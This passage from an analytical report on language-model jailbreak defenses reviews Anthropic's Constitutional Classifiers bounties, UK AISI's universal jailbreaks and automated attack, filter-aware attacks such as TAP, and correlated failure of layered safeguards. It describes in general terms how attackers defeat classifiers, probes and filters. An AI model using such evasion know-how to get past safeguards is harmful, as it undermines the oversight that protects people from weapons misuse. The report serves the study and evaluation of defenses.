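Scoring each request by its best attack instead gives an attack success rate of 100% at the half-detail standard, since even the most resistant question had four successful reports. Sharma and colleagues use the stricter test because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions and can't check them. They also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, so some of the "successful" answers were probably of little use.

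The bounty has two larger weaknesses as evidence for a usable defense. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. One report also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a bug that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the bug.

An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Some of these jailbreaks targeted classifiers in general, but the set was fixed.

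For a week in February 2025, Anthropic then let the public attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. They could read the published design, and an automatic grader judged their attempts. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

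### The successor

Anthropic continued testing through an invitation-only program, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The program ended in May 2025, and participants then moved on to testing the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the original design had trouble with answers that were clearly harmful only when read with the request. They replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the request.

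That required 50% more computation, so Anthropic put a check that uses less in front of it. In the final version, a linear probe reads the model's hidden states at every layer as it writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

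Human red-teamers tested each version with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
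| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The last version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the original design, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time, assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently. The questions, the rewards and the guarded model also changed between some rounds.

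A more direct reason for caution is that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, although the bounty itself produced none. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, which says the experts used automated tools and substantial effort. Testing of the final version also found no universal jailbreak, but it involved only about a third as many attempts as the bounty.

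### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been more successful than the bounty hunters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, they broke one system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for another system released six months later. Protection also depends on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

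AISI has also developed an automated attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that it found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, using only information about whether each request was blocked. The attack used about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, and $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. Developing it took months. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

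Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

OpenAI reports large improvements since then. Its newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers, later review of traffic and stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts. In the system card, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing, checks against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new rounds of automated attacks.

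The new attacks are more informative than the old jailbreaks, which tend to work badly on a new model whether or not it is safer, as the re-sent messages in *Adaptive Adversaries* did. A refusal rate also can't be compared with AISI's results, which measure how long an expert needs to find an attack that works.

Outside testing of this kind depends on the companies' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand access to models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

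### Is it enough to raise the cost?

If experts can break every system, a provider might reasonably ask why its safeguards must withstand an attacker who knows everything about them. In research tests, the defense usually stays fixed and the attacker can try as often as the budget allows. A provider can limit queries, ban accounts, patch weaknesses and add layers. Real attackers also have no grader to tell them whether an answer is right. Anthropic notes about its demo that someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the answer, which is slow and difficult.

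A defense that eventually fails can still be valuable if it delays attackers. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers supports this argument well. AISI ran it on accounts exempt from bans. If a provider closed each account after 1,000 queries, the attacker would need 660 accounts, and the provider should easily notice that many similar queries. AISI recommends monitoring patterns across traffic instead of judging each exchange alone. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack.

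Banning accounts would be less effective against a skilled attacker. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's latest system took 30 hours to find. At that program's average pace, an attacker would make about 3,400 attempts in that time, which would require four accounts under the same rule.

An attacker also needs to find a jailbreak only once. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took 30 hours to find, the effort comes to less than two minutes per person. The 10-minute break in AISI's tests was quick because someone else had already found and published the weakness. A patch can prevent this reuse, but only if the provider learns of the jailbreak before it spreads, and an attacker who wants to keep using it has a strong reason to keep it secret.

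Some jailbreaks make the model less capable whenever they are used. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks that evaded the original classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The size of the drop depends on the jailbreak, though, and AISI's universal jailbreaks got answers almost as accurate as an unguarded model's.

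Relying on the effort an attack takes is therefore sound for closed systems with active monitoring, but weak for open models, whose developers can't ban anyone or patch copies that people have already downloaded. A provider that relies on this still has to know how much effort the easiest attack takes, and people who have studied the defense are the most likely to find that attack. Most of the hours reported here date from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have since become much better at developing attacks, so the labor involved has probably fallen. The argument also relies heavily on patching and bans, and the tests don't show how well these work. Anthropic made no changes to the classifiers during its demo, and AISI's accounts could not be banned.

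### Filters against attackers who ignore them

The provider's remaining argument is for adding layers of defense. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to support it. The study tested ten existing attacks on seven models behind six filters and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack.

PromptGuard, one of the six, also flagged every harmless request, as it had in the tests by Mia and colleagues, but the finding holds fairly well when PromptGuard is excluded. OpenAI's o3, used as a filter, let through at most 9% of the prompts from any attack, but it also flagged 14% of harmless requests on similar topics and took about seven seconds per exchange.

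A larger problem is that the main experiments assume attackers who don't know about the filters. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this and add a small test with an attacker who does. They used TAP, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to another. With no filter, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time. With OpenAI's moderation filter in place, the standard version, which stops when a judge rates the answer harmful, succeeded 28.4% of the time. When TAP stopped only if the answer also got past the filter, it succeeded 88.3% of the time.

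Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed for jailbreaking. In this test, however, the average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4, which is very little extra effort. The result covers one filter and one small model, but it is consistent with the high attack success rates against four filters in the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues.

### Why layers fail together

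Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of harmful requests would get past both. But suppose one harmful request in five is well disguised, and each filter misses half of the disguised requests and none of the others. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but now 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of harmful requests get past both, even though neither filter affects the other. An attacker who sends only disguised requests gets 25% of them through.

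For any two layers with miss rates a and b, the chance that both miss the same request is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + r\,s_a s_b, \qquad s_m = \sqrt{m - m^2}$$

where r is the correlation between their misses and s_m is the standard deviation for a miss rate m. In the example, r is about 0.44.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. The strongest was a guard model, a separate classifier for requests and answers. The others included a filter for improbable text, two probes of hidden states and a defense that votes over altered copies of the request. The attacker knew each defense and searched for fluent prompts that would get past it. The test also included harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

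| Safeguards | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

When attacked one at a time, the six weaker safeguards each let between 65% and 75% of requests succeed. If their failures were independent, multiplying those rates would give 14% of requests succeeding against all six, but the measured figure was 57%. The failures were correlated mostly because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the defense and others were hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness specific to that pair.

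Adding six layers of defense to the guard model made no clear difference to the attacker's success rate and tripled the refusals of harmless requests. The guard model was also less dependable than its 3% attack success rate suggests, because a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Other researchers have also defeated complete safeguard pipelines.

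Layering may help more in Anthropic's system, which combines a probe with a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and that together they stopped more jailbreaks than either alone. But the researchers measured this on about 7,000 stored exchanges, and an attacker who targets both layers could find requests that both miss. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states, which a probe reads, are much harder to manipulate than its output. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, however, a simpler probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests and none of the optimized ones. Their attacker could check every candidate prompt against the probe, which Anthropic's customers can't do. The 1,736 hours of human attacks on the combined system are therefore better evidence of its strength than either the stored exchanges or Alotaibi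 and Ahmed's result.
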